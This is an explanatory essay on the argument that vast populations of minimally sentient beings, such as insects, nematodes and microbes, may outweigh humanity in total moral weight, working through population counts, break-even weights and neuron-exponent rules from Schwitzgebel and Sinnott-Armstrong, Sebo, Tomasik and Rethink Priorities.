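# Whether Vast Numbers of Minimally Sentient Systems Outweigh Humanity

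## The argument that small systems outweigh humans by number

Some philosophers argue that the interests of small systems add up to more than the interests of all human beings. Small systems here are animals, microbes or computer processes that have at most a very simple mind and exist in great numbers. Insects are the usual example. The argument can work even if one ant matters far less than one person, as long as each ant matters a little and there are enough ants.

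*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong 2026) builds the insect version of the argument on two premises. The ethical premise is that the moral concern we owe to a being is proportional to its capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experience. The scientific premise is that insects, or at least many of them, have at least one-millionth as much of that capacity as the average human. There are about 10^19 insects. If all of them meet that threshold, their combined capacity is at least that of 10^13 (ten trillion) average humans, which is more than a thousand times the total for the actual human population of a little over eight billion. If only one insect in ten meets it, the ratio still exceeds a hundred to one.

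The authors describe the ethical premise as common among classical utilitarians and some others. Classical utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure and the least pain in total. The authors call the scientific premise "not unreasonable", but they do not assert either premise outright. They are troubled that the two premises together suggest that insect welfare might be our highest ethical priority.

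They also give a second argument, about artificial intelligence. If beings with a human-level capacity for conscious deliberation deserve rights at least equal to those of humans, and if AI systems will soon have that capacity, then those systems will have claims that rival ours. That argument depends on how sophisticated each system is, and it would hold for a single machine. The computer counterpart of the insect argument would involve a vast population of simple processes that each need little computing power.

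### The quantities involved

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A dog that feels pain from a thorn in its paw is sentient, but a thermostat that reacts to heat without feeling anything is not. Moral weight is how much one individual's welfare counts, on a scale that sets a typical human at 1. If an insect has a moral weight of one-millionth, a million such insects count for as much as one person.

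Because nobody knows for certain that insects are sentient, the calculation also uses expected weight, which is the probability that a system is sentient multiplied by its moral weight if it is. An insect with a 10 percent chance of sentience, and a weight of one-millionth if sentient, has an expected weight of one ten-millionth. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong use these figures when they imagine a citizens' panel that seats each species in proportion to its likelihood of sentience, its degree of sentience and its population. The panel would have about a hundred representatives of insects for every representative of humans.

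A population's total moral weight is the sum of its members' weights, so it can be large even when each member's weight is tiny. If each of 10^19 insects has one ten-millionth the moral weight of a human, their total weight equals that of 10^12 (a trillion) people. Populations whose members have more weight individually often have less in total. According to the introductory essay *Utilitarianism and Nonhuman Animals*, large animals such as elephants matter more on average, while small ones such as ants might matter more in total.

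Dominance occurs when one population's total is so large that the others hardly affect the sum. With a trillion insects and eight billion humans, humans make up less than one percent of the combined total. Ranking policies by that sum would mostly mean ranking them by their effects on insects.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a smaller case, in which a runaway trolley will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour. If each ant counts for one-millionth as much as a person, the colony counts for as much as ten people, and the calculation favours saving it. If the ants also have only a 10 percent chance of being sentient, their expected total falls to one person, and the calculation gives a tie. The verdict can therefore change with a tenfold difference in quantities that no one has measured. For the whole insect population, the margin is so wide that a tenfold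 difference doesn't change the verdict.

### Seven premises

The two-premise version leaves several assumptions unstated. Its core is the number of systems multiplied by the probability that each is sentient and by the weight of each if it is. Getting from that product to a claim about what anyone should do requires all of the following.

1. The systems are very numerous. Insects outnumber people by more than a billion to one, and other groups of small animals may be larger still.
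2. Each system has some chance of sentience. The chance may be small, but it must be above zero, since any number multiplied by zero is zero.
3. Each system's weight, if it is sentient, is not smaller than its numbers can make up for. A weight of one-millionth meets this condition for insects. A weight of one hundred-billionth does not: 10^19 insects would then have a total of a hundred million, far below the human total.
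4. Tiny probabilities count in full. A one-in-a-million chance of sentience gives a system one-millionth of the weight it would have if its sentience were certain, and there is no cut-off below which a chance may be ignored.
5. Welfare adds up across individuals. Enough faint pleasures can together exceed one rich human life, and enough faint pains can exceed one human agony.
6. The count picks out the right individuals. Ten million ants must be ten million subjects of experience, rather than one colony with one mind, and a computer process must be a separate subject from its copies.
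7. A larger total gives a reason to act. If nobody could tell what helps insects, or if people had duties to other humans that no sum could override, the total might be correct and still have little bearing on conduct.

Versions of the argument depend on these claims to different degrees. The fourth premise matters little for insects, because a probability of 10 percent is hardly tiny, but the case for microbes depends mostly on it. The third premise would be almost unnecessary if every being with moral standing had an equal stake in life, a view Sebo discusses in his 2025 book. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that two ants on a trolley track would then outweigh one human stranger. They add that although Sebo regards this view and several others as live possibilities, it does not follow that their all being true together is a live possibility.

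Someone might find each of the seven premises fairly plausible and still find all seven together improbable. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all were true would be about 21 percent. The argument would still matter, since a one-in-five chance that humanity is a minor part of the moral total would be uncomfortable to ignore. But some premises are more secure than others, and people dispute whether they are independent.

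The fifth and seventh premises follow directly from utilitarianism, which holds that welfare can be added up and that people should maximise the sum. Jeff Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, argues that non-utilitarians who accept a duty to help others, or a duty not to harm them, must also decide between a few large animals and many small ones when it is impossible to help or spare both. Those who give rights or relationships more importance than welfare may decide differently.

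### How the argument developed

*Towards Welfare Biology*, a 1995 paper by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, named the field and proposed the study of living things with respect to their welfare. Ng reasoned that pleasure and pain use energy, so evolution will tend to give an organism, including a small animal, only as much feeling as it needs to motivate action.

Brian Tomasik (2009) took up that idea on an internet forum in *Sentience and brain size*, as one of several doubts about whether larger brains feel more. He assumed 10^18 insects, a 10 percent chance that they are sentient, and suffering one-thousandth as intense as a human's. This gave the equivalent of 10^14 humans, against roughly 10^10 actual ones. The ratio of ten thousand to one is a hundred times that in the citizens' panel example, although Tomasik started from a tenth as many insects, because he weighted each insect's suffering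 at one-thousandth of a human's rather than one-millionth. Both weights were round numbers for illustration, and both calculations favour insects because insects outnumber humans by so much, not because anyone has measured the weights. Tomasik himself thought it was wrong to rely on a single best guess and preferred to spread his credence over many ratios. In a 2012 note he wrote that he had been confused about consciousness in 2009 and remained uncertain whether more powerful brains should get more weight.

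In a 2010 paper on population dynamics and suffering in the wild, the philosopher Oscar Horta argued against the idyllic picture of animal life. Many small animals have huge numbers of offspring, most of which die very young, so their lives may contain more suffering than happiness. If insects' lives are bad on the whole, and their combined welfare outweighs humanity's, that is a reason to want fewer insects, or better lives for those that exist.

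Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, brought these strands into academic ethics. In an earlier chapter, *Moral Circle Explosion* (2022), he argued that quintillions of beings, invertebrates and certain AI systems among them, deserve at least a little moral concern. He reasoned that moral standing may reach much further than people usually suppose, which nobody should rule out in advance, and that human actions now affect creatures of many species, in other nations and in future generations. His 2023 paper, which he says builds on Ng, Horta and Tomasik, works out what this means for priorities. He assumes classical utilitarianism for simplicity, not because he rejects other theories, and he assumes that beings with larger brains and longer lives tend to have a greater capacity for welfare. Even so, he concludes that insects can take priority over humans, and microbes or AI systems over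 insects. He calls one result the rebugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of tiny, barely happy animals is better than a small population of very happy large ones. He calls another Pascal's bugging, in which beings very unlikely to be sentient take priority because there are so many of them.

Two books then brought the question to a wider public. Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) proposed rules for beings whose sentience is in doubt. Birch counts all adult insects as sentience candidates, meaning that there is a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough evidence to design precautions. He places nematode worms a step lower, as priorities for investigation. The following year Sebo, in *The Moral Circle*, argued that humans should stop assuming that they always come first. In their review of both books and a 2025 work by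 the anthropologist Webb Keane on how cultures treat animals, robots and gods, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong complain that all three authors approach a radical conclusion but then give only modest advice. Sebo's book, for instance, does not address the choice between a human stranger and ten million ants.

### Accepting the conclusion or rejecting a premise

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that if certain ethical principles are correct, humanity deserves far less priority than it usually gets. A reader who is confident of the principles can accept that conclusion, but one who is more confident that the conclusion is absurd can infer that at least one of the principles is false.

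Sebo accepts the conclusion in theory, but holds that practical limits may often keep people from having to act on it. He argues that every moral theory has some implications that seem implausible, and that self-interest, bias towards our own species, attachment to the status quo and a poor feel for large numbers would make this conclusion seem implausible to us even if it were true. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong similarly suggest that our moral intuitions might be as unreliable here as our intuitions about throwing rocks would be at the edge of a black hole.

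This is a good reason to give the feeling of absurdity less weight, but it is not evidence for the premises, which also rest partly on intuition. The claim that welfare adds up, for example, is appealing largely because we judge it better to save two people than one. Someone who distrusts intuitions about ants needs to explain why that judgement can be trusted when it is extended to ten billion billion cases.

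Rejecting a premise is difficult because the absurdity of the conclusion does not show which premise is false. Sebo lists the main options for a utilitarian. They can deny that pleasure and pain are all that matters, and then perhaps that human and ant welfare are comparable at all. They can also deny that the world with the most total pleasure is the best, or that people must always bring about the best world. Where the argument depends on extremely small probabilities, they can refuse to let those probabilities guide decisions. Each option has consequences well beyond insects, and a person who adopts one only when insects come up has not given a reason for it.

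Some people argue that human sophistication gives us priority over every other animal, whatever the numbers. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously convenient that the only threshold that matters should fall just below humans. If rationality and emotional depth confer priority, then a future AI or biologically engineered being with more of both would seem to have priority over us.

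In the preprint of *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) took no stand on whether to accept the conditional's conclusion or reject one of its premises. In the published version, they report that one of them is tempted to conclude that humanity does not deserve the priority it usually receives, while the other is more inclined to replace or qualify any principle that implies this.

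## Population counts and the break-even weight

The break-even weight is the weight each small system would need for its population's total to equal the total of all humans. Since each human counts as 1, it is a simple division:

break-even weight = number of humans ÷ number of small systems

With 8.1 billion humans and 10^19 small animals, the break-even weight is about 1 in 1.2 billion. If each animal's expected weight is higher than that, together they outweigh humanity. The number of humans is well known, so the accuracy of this figure depends on how well researchers can count the animals.

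### Counting animals in the soil

Nematodes are tiny roundworms, and they outnumber every other kind of animal. The most thorough count of those in soil comes from van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues (2019), in *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale*. They compiled 6,759 samples of the top 15 centimetres of soil, from all continents, in which researchers had counted the worms under a microscope. The median sample held 2,329 worms per 100 grams of dry soil in tundra and 81 in hot deserts. The team left out Antarctica, averaged the remaining samples into 1,876 squares of about one square kilometre each, and trained a machine-learning model to predict the density in each square from 73 global maps of climate, soil, vegetation and other conditions. Applying the model to soils worldwide gave a total of 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes, plus or minus 0.64 × 10^20.

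That margin of about 15 percent is probably too narrow. When the team tested the model on samples that were not used to build it, the model explained only 43 percent of the variation between places. Errors at single sites partly cancel out in a global sum, but some of the known problems all lower the estimate. Extraction methods recover fewer than half the worms in some soil samples, and the count leaves out worms that live deeper in the soil or in the leaf litter of tropical forests. The true number is therefore more likely to be above the estimate than below it.

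Arthropods are animals with jointed legs and an outer skeleton, such as insects, spiders and mites. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) used a simpler method in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*. They gathered about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites, averaged the density in each biome (a region with a broad type of climate and vegetation), and multiplied it by the biome's area. Boreal forest had about 200,000 soil arthropods per square metre and desert about 1,000. The total came to 10^19, with a range from half to twice that number. The team deliberately made the range wide by adding up the low ends for all biomes and then the high ends, as if every error went in the same direction. They also warn that researchers tend to sample in seasons when the animals are plentiful, which would make the count too high.

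Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's figure of 10^19 insects is the same size as this total, but more than 95 percent of the animals in the total are mites, which are related to spiders, and springtails, which zoologists no longer class as insects. That leaves fewer than 5 × 10^17 soil arthropods that could be insects, about 5 × 10^16 of them ants. Arthropods above ground are larger and add little to the number, although data on flying insects are scarce.

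The habit of counting all these animals as insects may go back to 1960. Tomasik's page *How many wild animals are there*, on Reducing Suffering, suggests that the popular figures of 10^18 and 10^19 come from the entomologist C. B. Williams. Williams multiplied the density in soil at an experimental station in southeast England, 5 to 10 insects per square centimetre, by the Earth's land area. This gave 8 × 10^18, which he cut to a working figure of 10^18 to allow for cold regions. Tomasik thinks that Williams counted springtails as insects, and probably mites too. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has studied invertebrate welfare, likewise gives 1 to 10 quintillion insects (10^18 to 10^19). Even the low end of that range is twice the number that Rosenberg's best estimate allows.

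On the citizens' panel described earlier, insects had about a hundred seats for every human seat. With 5 × 10^17 insects instead of 10^19, they would have about six. Insects would still have the majority, but a tenfold error could remove it. Someone who thinks mites and springtails are as likely to be sentient as ants, and matter as much, can keep the figure of 10^19.

Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that there are 3 × 10^18 springtails, with a range from 1 to 6 × 10^18. Potapov, Guerra and colleagues (2023), in *Globally invariant metabolism but density-diversity mismatch in springtails*, estimate about 2 × 10^18. The two teams' estimates of springtails' total weight differ much more, by a factor of about four, but that doesn't affect the count of individuals.

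### Counting everything else

Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, combined hundreds of studies into a census of all living things. They mainly estimated mass, but a supplementary table, which Reducing Suffering reproduces, gives numbers of individuals to the nearest power of ten: 10^21 nematodes, 10^20 marine arthropods, 10^18 land arthropods and 10^30 bacteria. The nematode figure includes those in the sea and is consistent with the soil count, which would also round to 10^21. The land arthropod figure drew on Williams. Rosenberg's later study, which shares two authors with the census, raised it tenfold.

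Researchers count microbes by measuring the number of cells in a given volume and multiplying by the size of the habitat. Bar-On and colleagues did this for the ocean with three datasets, which gave 1.7 × 10^29, 1.3 × 10^29 and 8 × 10^28 cells, and took an average of about 1.2 × 10^29. The deep subsurface is much harder to sample. An early estimate put 3 × 10^30 cells in the sediment under the seafloor, but a later team found that the samples behind it were unrepresentative and cut the number to 3 × 10^29.

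Bar-On and colleagues give a tenfold uncertainty in either direction for the total mass of bacteria, and much of it comes from not knowing how many cells cling to rock in deep aquifers. About 90 percent of bacterial mass is deep underground, where cells metabolize very slowly. Someone who thinks such cells shouldn't count could use only the cells in soil and seawater, which number about 2 × 10^29, a fifth of the total number.

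### The break-even weights

The table divides 8.1 billion humans by each count.

| Population | Number alive | Uncertainty | Break-even weight | Source of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil ants | 5 × 10^16 | 1 to 9 × 10^16 | 1 in 6 million | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| Soil arthropods except mites and springtails | under 5 × 10^17 | same method as the row below | above 1 in 62 million | Rosenberg and colleagues |
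| All soil arthropods | 10^19 | 0.5 to 2 × 10^19 | 1 in 1.2 billion | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| Marine arthropods | 10^20 | nearest power of ten | 1 in 12 billion | Bar-On and colleagues |
| Soil nematodes | 4.4 × 10^20 | ± 0.64 × 10^20 | 1 in 54 billion | van den Hoogen and colleagues |
| All nematodes | 10^21 | nearest power of ten | 1 in 120 billion | Bar-On and colleagues |
| Bacteria | 10^30 | nearest power of ten | 1 in 1.2 × 10^20 | Bar-On and colleagues |

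A weight of 1 in 1.2 billion means that 1.2 billion soil arthropods together count for as much as one person. In boreal forest, that many live under an area slightly smaller than a football pitch. A year of one arthropod's life would count for as much as about 0.026 seconds of a person's life. For a soil nematode, the equivalent is about 0.0006 seconds.

These weights are thresholds, not estimates of how much an arthropod or a nematode matters. They should be compared with the animal's expected weight, which already includes the probability of sentience. For example, if a nematode has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sentient, its weight if sentient would have to be 1 in 54 million for nematodes to equal humans in total expected weight.

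Rethink Priorities warns that many estimates of invertebrate numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. Such an error often wouldn't change whether the animals outweigh humans. If a nematode has an expected weight of one ten-millionth, about 5,400 times the break-even weight, soil nematodes would outweigh humans even if the count were a thousand times too high. If the expected weight were instead one trillionth, their total weight would be about one-eighteenth of humanity's, and they would still weigh less than humans if the count were ten times higher.

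A tenfold error in the count changes the total as much as a tenfold error in the weight. But counts of soil animals are probably right to within a factor of ten, whereas nobody has a method for measuring weights. The illustrative weights in Tomasik (2009) and in Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong differ by a factor of a thousand for the same animals, and the gap can be much larger for simpler creatures. A better survey of nematodes would therefore reduce only the smaller of the two uncertainties. Counts matter most when the expected weight is close to the break-even weight, as it is for insects in the strict sense on the citizens' panel's figures.

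### Animals alive, births and years of life

All the counts in the table are of individuals alive at one time. One could also count births per year or the total years lived by a population's members. In a population of stable size, the number alive equals the number of births per year multiplied by the average lifespan in years.

The choice makes a large difference for broilers, the chickens raised for meat. Reducing Suffering works through the American figures for 2010, when the industry killed about 9.2 billion of them. If each bird lived about six weeks, there were 8.7 generations in the year, and so about 1.1 billion birds alive at any time. The United States then had about 310 million people and 4 million births a year. There were three to four living broilers per person and, assuming as many were born as killed, about 2,300 broilers born per baby. The second ratio is over 600 times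 the first because a person lives over 600 times as long as a broiler.

The gap can be even larger for very small animals. A female dust mite lives at most 70 days and lays 60 to 100 eggs, and in a stable population all but two of those offspring on average die before they reproduce. If the average soil arthropod lives for a month, 1.2 × 10^20 are born each year. That is nearly a trillion for every human birth, compared with 1.2 billion living soil arthropods for every living human. By van den Hoogen and colleagues' figures, nematodes produce almost as much new body mass in a month of the growing season as their whole population contains. But some bacteria deep underground take thousands of years to replace their mass, so a count of their new cells in a year would be far smaller than the count of living ones.

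Total welfare over a period depends on how long animals live as well as how many there are. An animal that feels mild discomfort for two months has twice as much of it as one that feels the same discomfort for one month. The break-even calculation can use the number alive because a steady population of a billion animals lives through a billion animal-years every year, however fast its members die and are replaced. The calculation requires the average number alive across the year, so the tendency to sample arthropods in good seasons matters more here than it would for a count at the yearly peak.

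A sum over years of life can account for early death without counting births instead, because short lives mean more deaths per animal-year, and each painful death lowers the average welfare of those years. Tomasik similarly suggests that small animals with many offspring probably suffer more relative to their degree of sentience, because dying takes up a larger part of their lives. Births and deaths are the right unit only if something matters once per individual, however long it lives, as it may on the view that every being with moral standing has an equal stake in life. On that view, a year's deaths among mites would count one for one against a year's deaths among humans.

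Counting years of life also assumes that a year feels equally long to every animal. Rethink Priorities points out that smaller animals tend to process information faster, so a minute might feel longer to a honey bee than to a person. The evidence for this is thin, and the organisation calls for more research. If a mite felt ten minutes pass for each minute on the clock, soil arthropods would break even at a weight of 1 in 12 billion per felt minute, rather than 1 in 1.2 billion.

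## The weight of a single small system

Soil nematodes together match humanity's total weight if each has an expected weight of 1/54 billion of a person's, and soil arthropods do so at 1/1.2 billion. Whether they reach those thresholds depends on the rule used to turn facts about an animal into a weight. A nematode has the same weight as a person under some rules and less than a quadrillionth of that under others.

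### Rules for assigning weight

The simplest rule gives every sentient being the same weight. According to Tomasik, most animal-rights philosophers accept this rule, under which a mouse's pain counts as much as a whale's if they are in similar distress.

Another rule makes weight proportional to the number of neurons. A human has about 86 billion and the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302, so the worm's weight is about one 285-millionth of a human's.

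Both rules fit one formula:

weight = (animal's neurons ÷ human's neurons)^b

The power b is the neuron exponent. With b = 0, all animals have equal weight, and with b = 1, weight is proportional to neuron count. Between 0 and 1, weight falls more slowly than neuron count. With b = 0.5, for example, an animal with a hundredth of our neurons has a tenth of our weight. Above 1, weight falls faster than neuron count.

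One could also divide the logarithm of the animal's neuron count by the logarithm of ours. A nematode would then have a weight of 0.23, and two ants would count for about as much as one person. This rule is technically flawed because the weight depends on the unit used to count neurons. If we count in thousands, a nematode has 0.302 units, so both the logarithm and the weight are negative.

The table applies these rules to soil ants, with 250,000 neurons each, and to soil nematodes, with 302. The totals assume that every animal is certainly sentient.

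| Rule | Weight of one ant | All soil ants, relative to humanity | Weight of one nematode | All soil nematodes, relative to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality (b = 0) | 1 | 6.2 million times | 1 | 54 billion times |
| Logarithm | 0.49 | 3 million times | 0.23 | 12 billion times |
| b = 0.4 | 1 in 160 | 38,000 times | 1 in 2,400 | 23 million times |
| b = 0.5 | 1 in 590 | 10,500 times | 1 in 17,000 | 3.2 million times |
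| b = 1 | 1 in 344,000 | 18 times | 1 in 285 million | 190 times |
| b = 2 | 1 in 118 billion | 1/19,000 | 1 in 8 × 10^16 | 1/1,500,000 |

### Scores from many traits

Rethink Priorities set out to estimate the welfare ranges of eleven farmed species with a method that doesn't rely on neurons. A welfare range is the distance between an animal's best and worst states, as a fraction of the human distance. Nobody can measure the intensity of a feeling directly, so the researchers began with theories of what feelings are for, such as motivating an animal, letting it compare options on a single scale, or helping it learn. They then looked for traits that ought to go with those functions. *The Welfare Range Table* records the evidence on more than 90 of these traits.

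Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* explains how the team turned this evidence into numbers. If reviewers judged that a species "likely" has a trait, a program picked a probability between 75 and 100 percent and then drew a yes or a no at that probability. It did this 10,000 times for every trait. Traits the team was confident about counted five times as much as the others, and traits with no evidence counted as absent. The program then compared each animal's total with the human total, assuming that humans have every trait. The team used eight versions of this comparison. Some used the plain ratio of the totals and another cubed the totals first, so an animal with a third of the human score got either 1/3 or 1/27. After a small adjustment for how fast the species sees, the team multiplied the result by the probability that the species is sentient.

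The median results were 0.071 for bees, 0.013 for black soldier flies and 0.002 for silkworms. These are expected weights because they include the probability of sentience. They are very uncertain, with 5th to 95th percentile ranges of 0 to 0.461 for bees and 0 to 0.073 for silkworms. If a soil ant had the silkworm's median weight of 0.002, soil ants would together outweigh humans about 12,000 times over. A bee has about 950,000 neurons, so weighting by neuron count would give it 1/90,000 of a human's weight. The trait method's median for bees is more than 6,000 times higher.

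Part of this gap comes from the scoring method. If all 90 traits counted equally, an animal with only one of them would score 1/90, or about 1 in 730,000 in the cubed version. The method can produce a score near the nematode's 1 in 285 million only if the probability of sentience is tiny. Rethink Priorities defends its approach by arguing that it should not assume differences between species without evidence, and the literature rarely shows that an animal lacks a trait. Counting unknown traits as absent, however, lowers the scores. The team admits that recording traits only as present or absent is crude, since it treats parental care in chickens and humans as the same trait. It finds it implausible that bees score higher than salmon but saw no principled way to correct this, and it describes all its estimates as placeholders.

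*Weighing animal welfare*, a book edited by Fischer (2024), also presents the project's results. It gives black soldier flies a higher figure, 0.073, and has none for larvae such as silkworms. In *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, Vasco Grilo fitted a neuron exponent to the book's estimates and found that b = 0.188 accounts for 79 percent of their variance. With that exponent, a nematode would have a weight of about 1 in 39. But the book covers no animal with fewer neurons than a shrimp, to which Grilo assigns 86,000, so applying the fit to a worm with 302 neurons extrapolates far beyond the data. The project's researchers have also said that they did not design their models for nematodes.

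### Why neuron counts are not enough

*What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, Shriver's report for the project, begins with an example of how people use neuron counts. A human has about 390 times as many neurons as a chicken. Suppose one policy raises the welfare of ten people by two points each, and another raises the welfare of 5,000 chickens by one point each. Weighting welfare in proportion to neuron count gives the first policy 20 points and the second just under 13, so the ten people come first.

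Shriver found few explicit arguments that more neurons mean more moral weight. The obvious one is that neuron counts match our intuitions about which animals matter more, since humans have more neurons than chimpanzees, chimpanzees more than dogs, and dogs more than chickens. But elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, and few people think an elephant matters three times as much as a human. These intuitions may also be unreliable. Our feelings about which animals are cute follow a pattern too, but that doesn't mean cuteness determines moral weight.

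Evidence from human brains doesn't show that more neurons make feelings stronger. Some studies link greater volume in certain brain areas to more intense pain or pleasure, but the most common finding in chronic pain is a loss of volume in areas associated with pain. In 2013 a team led by Wager trained a program to detect physical pain from brain scans with over 90 percent accuracy. Its accuracy depended on areas where activity fell as well as areas where it rose. Pain seems to depend on the pattern of activity rather than the amount.

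A brain's capacity to process information also depends on how many connections its neurons have, how fast they fire and how closely they are packed. Many neurons in large animals serve only to run a large body. Shriver concludes that weighting animals by neuron count is better than ignoring them, and that neuron counts are useful as part of a combined measure. On their own, he concludes, they are likely to favour humans too much.

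This evidence reduces confidence that b is exactly 1, but it doesn't support a particular alternative exponent or show whether the true relation would give small animals more or less weight.

### Arguments for and against weighting by brain size

Tomasik's essay on brain size, which he wrote after the 2009 forum post, sets out the philosophical arguments on both sides.

Robert Wiblin compares a mouse with an imaginary "Mouse+" that has the same brain plus extra machinery. Mouse+ can do everything the mouse can and much more, and it seems that the extra abilities should count for something. This supports giving larger brains more weight, but it doesn't show how much more. If the extra machinery only helps Mouse+ remember routes, it may add nothing to its pain.

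Larger brains also do more at once. Humans have about a thousand times as many neurons as rodents, and the brain areas that produce pleasure are about a thousand times larger by volume. If each part of that activity matters, a human would have far more of what matters than a rodent would.

A related argument involves dividing a brain. After surgeons disconnect a patient's two hemispheres, the patient can use each independently, so a whole brain seems to contain at least the makings of two smaller minds. Tomasik also imagines a scientist who moves half of someone's brain into another body and lets both halves recover. He suspects that most people would give the resulting two people more concern than the original one, though perhaps not twice as much. If each half has half the neurons, a neuron exponent of b gives the two together 2 × (1/2)^b times the original weight. That is 2 if brains count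 equally regardless of size (b = 0), 1.41 with b = 0.5, exactly 1 with b = 1, and 0.83 with b = 1.27. Anyone who thinks the two people matter more than the original must therefore accept an exponent below 1, at least for brains of this size.

The main argument for equality is that the strength of a signal may matter only in relation to the rest of the animal's signals. Harry, a human, is doing jumping jacks and enjoying his music, which produces 500 "I like this" messages in his brain. His knee hurts, and 500 neurons signal the pain. When the number falls to 50, he decides that his knee is fine and carries on. Sam, a snail, is moving towards something attractive, with 5 "I like this" messages. An electric shock produces 50 "ouch" messages, and he recoils at once. Both animals have 50 pain messages, but Harry barely notices his, while Sam's may be among the worst experiences he has had.

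The researcher Carl Shulman replied that if all of Harry's pleasures and pains became ten times weaker, Harry could still make most of his choices, but he would remember the earlier feelings as stronger and more important. Tomasik answers that Sam would say the same if his feelings became ten times weaker. The thought experiment therefore doesn't settle whether Sam's and Harry's scales are the same length. In *Experience size*, Trammell (2024) offers a way to accept the point about relative strength and still weight by size. One of two equally intense experiences can be bigger and so contain more welfare, much as a larger population can have more welfare than a smaller one whose members are equally happy.

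Weighting everything relative to the individual's own scale also has a strange result for very simple systems. A branch predictor is a circuit in a computer processor that guesses which instructions will come next, so that the processor can start on them early. If we treat it as an agent whose only goal is to guess correctly, then every wrong guess is the worst possible outcome for it. By the reasoning that favours Sam, each wrong guess would matter as much as a zebra being torn apart while conscious. Nearly everyone would reject this. Tomasik adds that if we described the circuit's goal as keeping delays short, a single wrong guess would no longer be the worst outcome. The worst state for so simple a system therefore depends on how an observer chooses to describe it.

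One might also object that if the number of neurons determined moral weight, people with larger brains would matter more. Men have slightly larger brains than women on average, but almost nobody thinks that men matter more. A defender of the neuron-count view can reply that the differences among humans are small and that treating people equally has good effects, though this makes human equality a useful policy rather than a basic truth.

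### Why a small brain may count for more per neuron

Even someone who accepts that size matters need not choose b = 1, because much of a large brain may do little for its owner's welfare. Only the neurons involved in feeling should count, and they probably make up a larger share of a bee's brain than of ours. Evolution has also kept insect brains small and economical, so they may run a similar process on far fewer cells. Large brains repeat the same circuits many times, which makes perception more precise but doesn't necessarily add new abilities. Tomasik cites counts of distinct behaviours: 59 for worker honeybees, 44 for De Brazza's monkeys and 22 for moose. Bottlenose dolphins had 123, only about twice as many as the bees, despite having vastly more neurons.

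He compares a small brain to a new company in which every employee has an important job, and a large brain to a corporation with whole departments doing similar work. As a rough rule, he suggests that a brain's moral weight grows with its number of neurons raised to the power 2/5. A human has about 10^5 times as many neurons as a cockroach, and he bases the exponent on his feeling that the human matters at most 100 times as much. The exponent therefore can't be evidence for that feeling. Someone who felt that a human matters 10,000 times as much would get an exponent of 4/5 by the same method.

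Tomasik also shows that the exponent can depend on whether we are weighing a single injury or a whole life. Suppose that a human brain consists of a million "insects", each with 10^5 neurons, and that a tenth of them are suffering at any moment. A punch in the face raises the number suffering from 100,000 to 200,000. The increase is 1,000,000 to the power 5/6, so the weight of a single injury grows as the 5/6 power of brain size. Over ten minutes of life, however, the person has 100,000 "insects" suffering throughout, or a million insect-minutes of suffering. A real insect that also suffers a tenth of the time has one minute, so the weight of a whole life grows in proportion to brain size.

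The exponent of 5/6 depends on numbers that Tomasik calls contrived. If the punch made only 1,000 more "insects" suffer, the exponent would be 1/2. He also cares more about a real insect than about a part of a human brain with equally many neurons, because the insect is more autonomous. Still, the distinction between whole lives and injuries matters for the argument from numbers. The total weight of a population concerns whole lives, for which the model gives an exponent of 1. A choice between preventing injuries to insects and preventing injuries to people would use the lower exponent, which favours the insects more.

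Exponents above 1 have defenders too. The forum post *Super additivity of consciousness* rejects the idea that ten animals with 100-gram brains could together have as much consciousness as one animal with a one-kilogram brain. On this view, consciousness comes from organising matter into larger and more complex structures, so it grows much faster than the number of neurons. The post offers this as an intuition, because its author thinks nobody can observe consciousness from outside, and it proposes no exponent. It also allows that the growth may level off for physical pain in large vertebrates, because pain is a simple function. This weakens the case for applying a high exponent to simple pains and pleasures, which are the experiences small animals are most likely to have.

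### The break-even neuron exponent

Just as there is a weight at which a population equals humanity, there is an exponent at which it does. The total weight of the small animals, in units of humanity's total, is the number of animals per human multiplied by the weight of each. Setting this equal to 1 and solving for b gives:

break-even b = log(animals per human) ÷ log(human neurons ÷ animal's neurons)

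There are 5.4 × 10^10 soil nematodes per human (logarithm 10.73), and a human has 2.85 × 10^8 times as many neurons as a nematode (logarithm 8.45). The break-even exponent on neuron count is therefore 10.73 / 8.45, or about 1.27. At any lower exponent, nematodes collectively outweigh humans if they are certainly sentient. If the nematode count were ten times too high, the break-even exponent would fall only to 1.15.

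The same calculation for ants uses 6.2 million ants per human and a neuron ratio of 344,000, and gives 6.79 / 5.54, or 1.23. The next table adds other groups, and its last column gives the probability of sentience at which each population would equal humanity in total weight if weight were proportional to neurons.

| Population | Neurons per animal | Total neurons, relative to humanity | Break-even exponent | Break-even probability at b = 1 |
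|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil ants (5 × 10^16) | 250,000 | 18 times | 1.23 | 5.6% |
| Soil termites (10^17) | 100,000 | 14 times | 1.19 | 7% |
| All soil arthropods (10^19) | 15,000 | 215 times | 1.35 | 0.5% |
| All soil arthropods (10^19) | 3,800 | 55 times | 1.24 | 1.8% |
| Soil nematodes (4.4 × 10^20) | 302 | 190 times | 1.27 | 0.5% |

The neuron counts for arthropods are the least reliable numbers here. Vinding's *Reasons to include insects in animal advocacy* gives 15,000 as an average for land arthropods. The 3,800 follows from Grilo's figures of 6,000 for a springtail and 2,750 for a mite, which he got by asking an AI model to guess. The two counts differ by a factor of four, but the break-even exponent changes only from 1.35 to 1.24.

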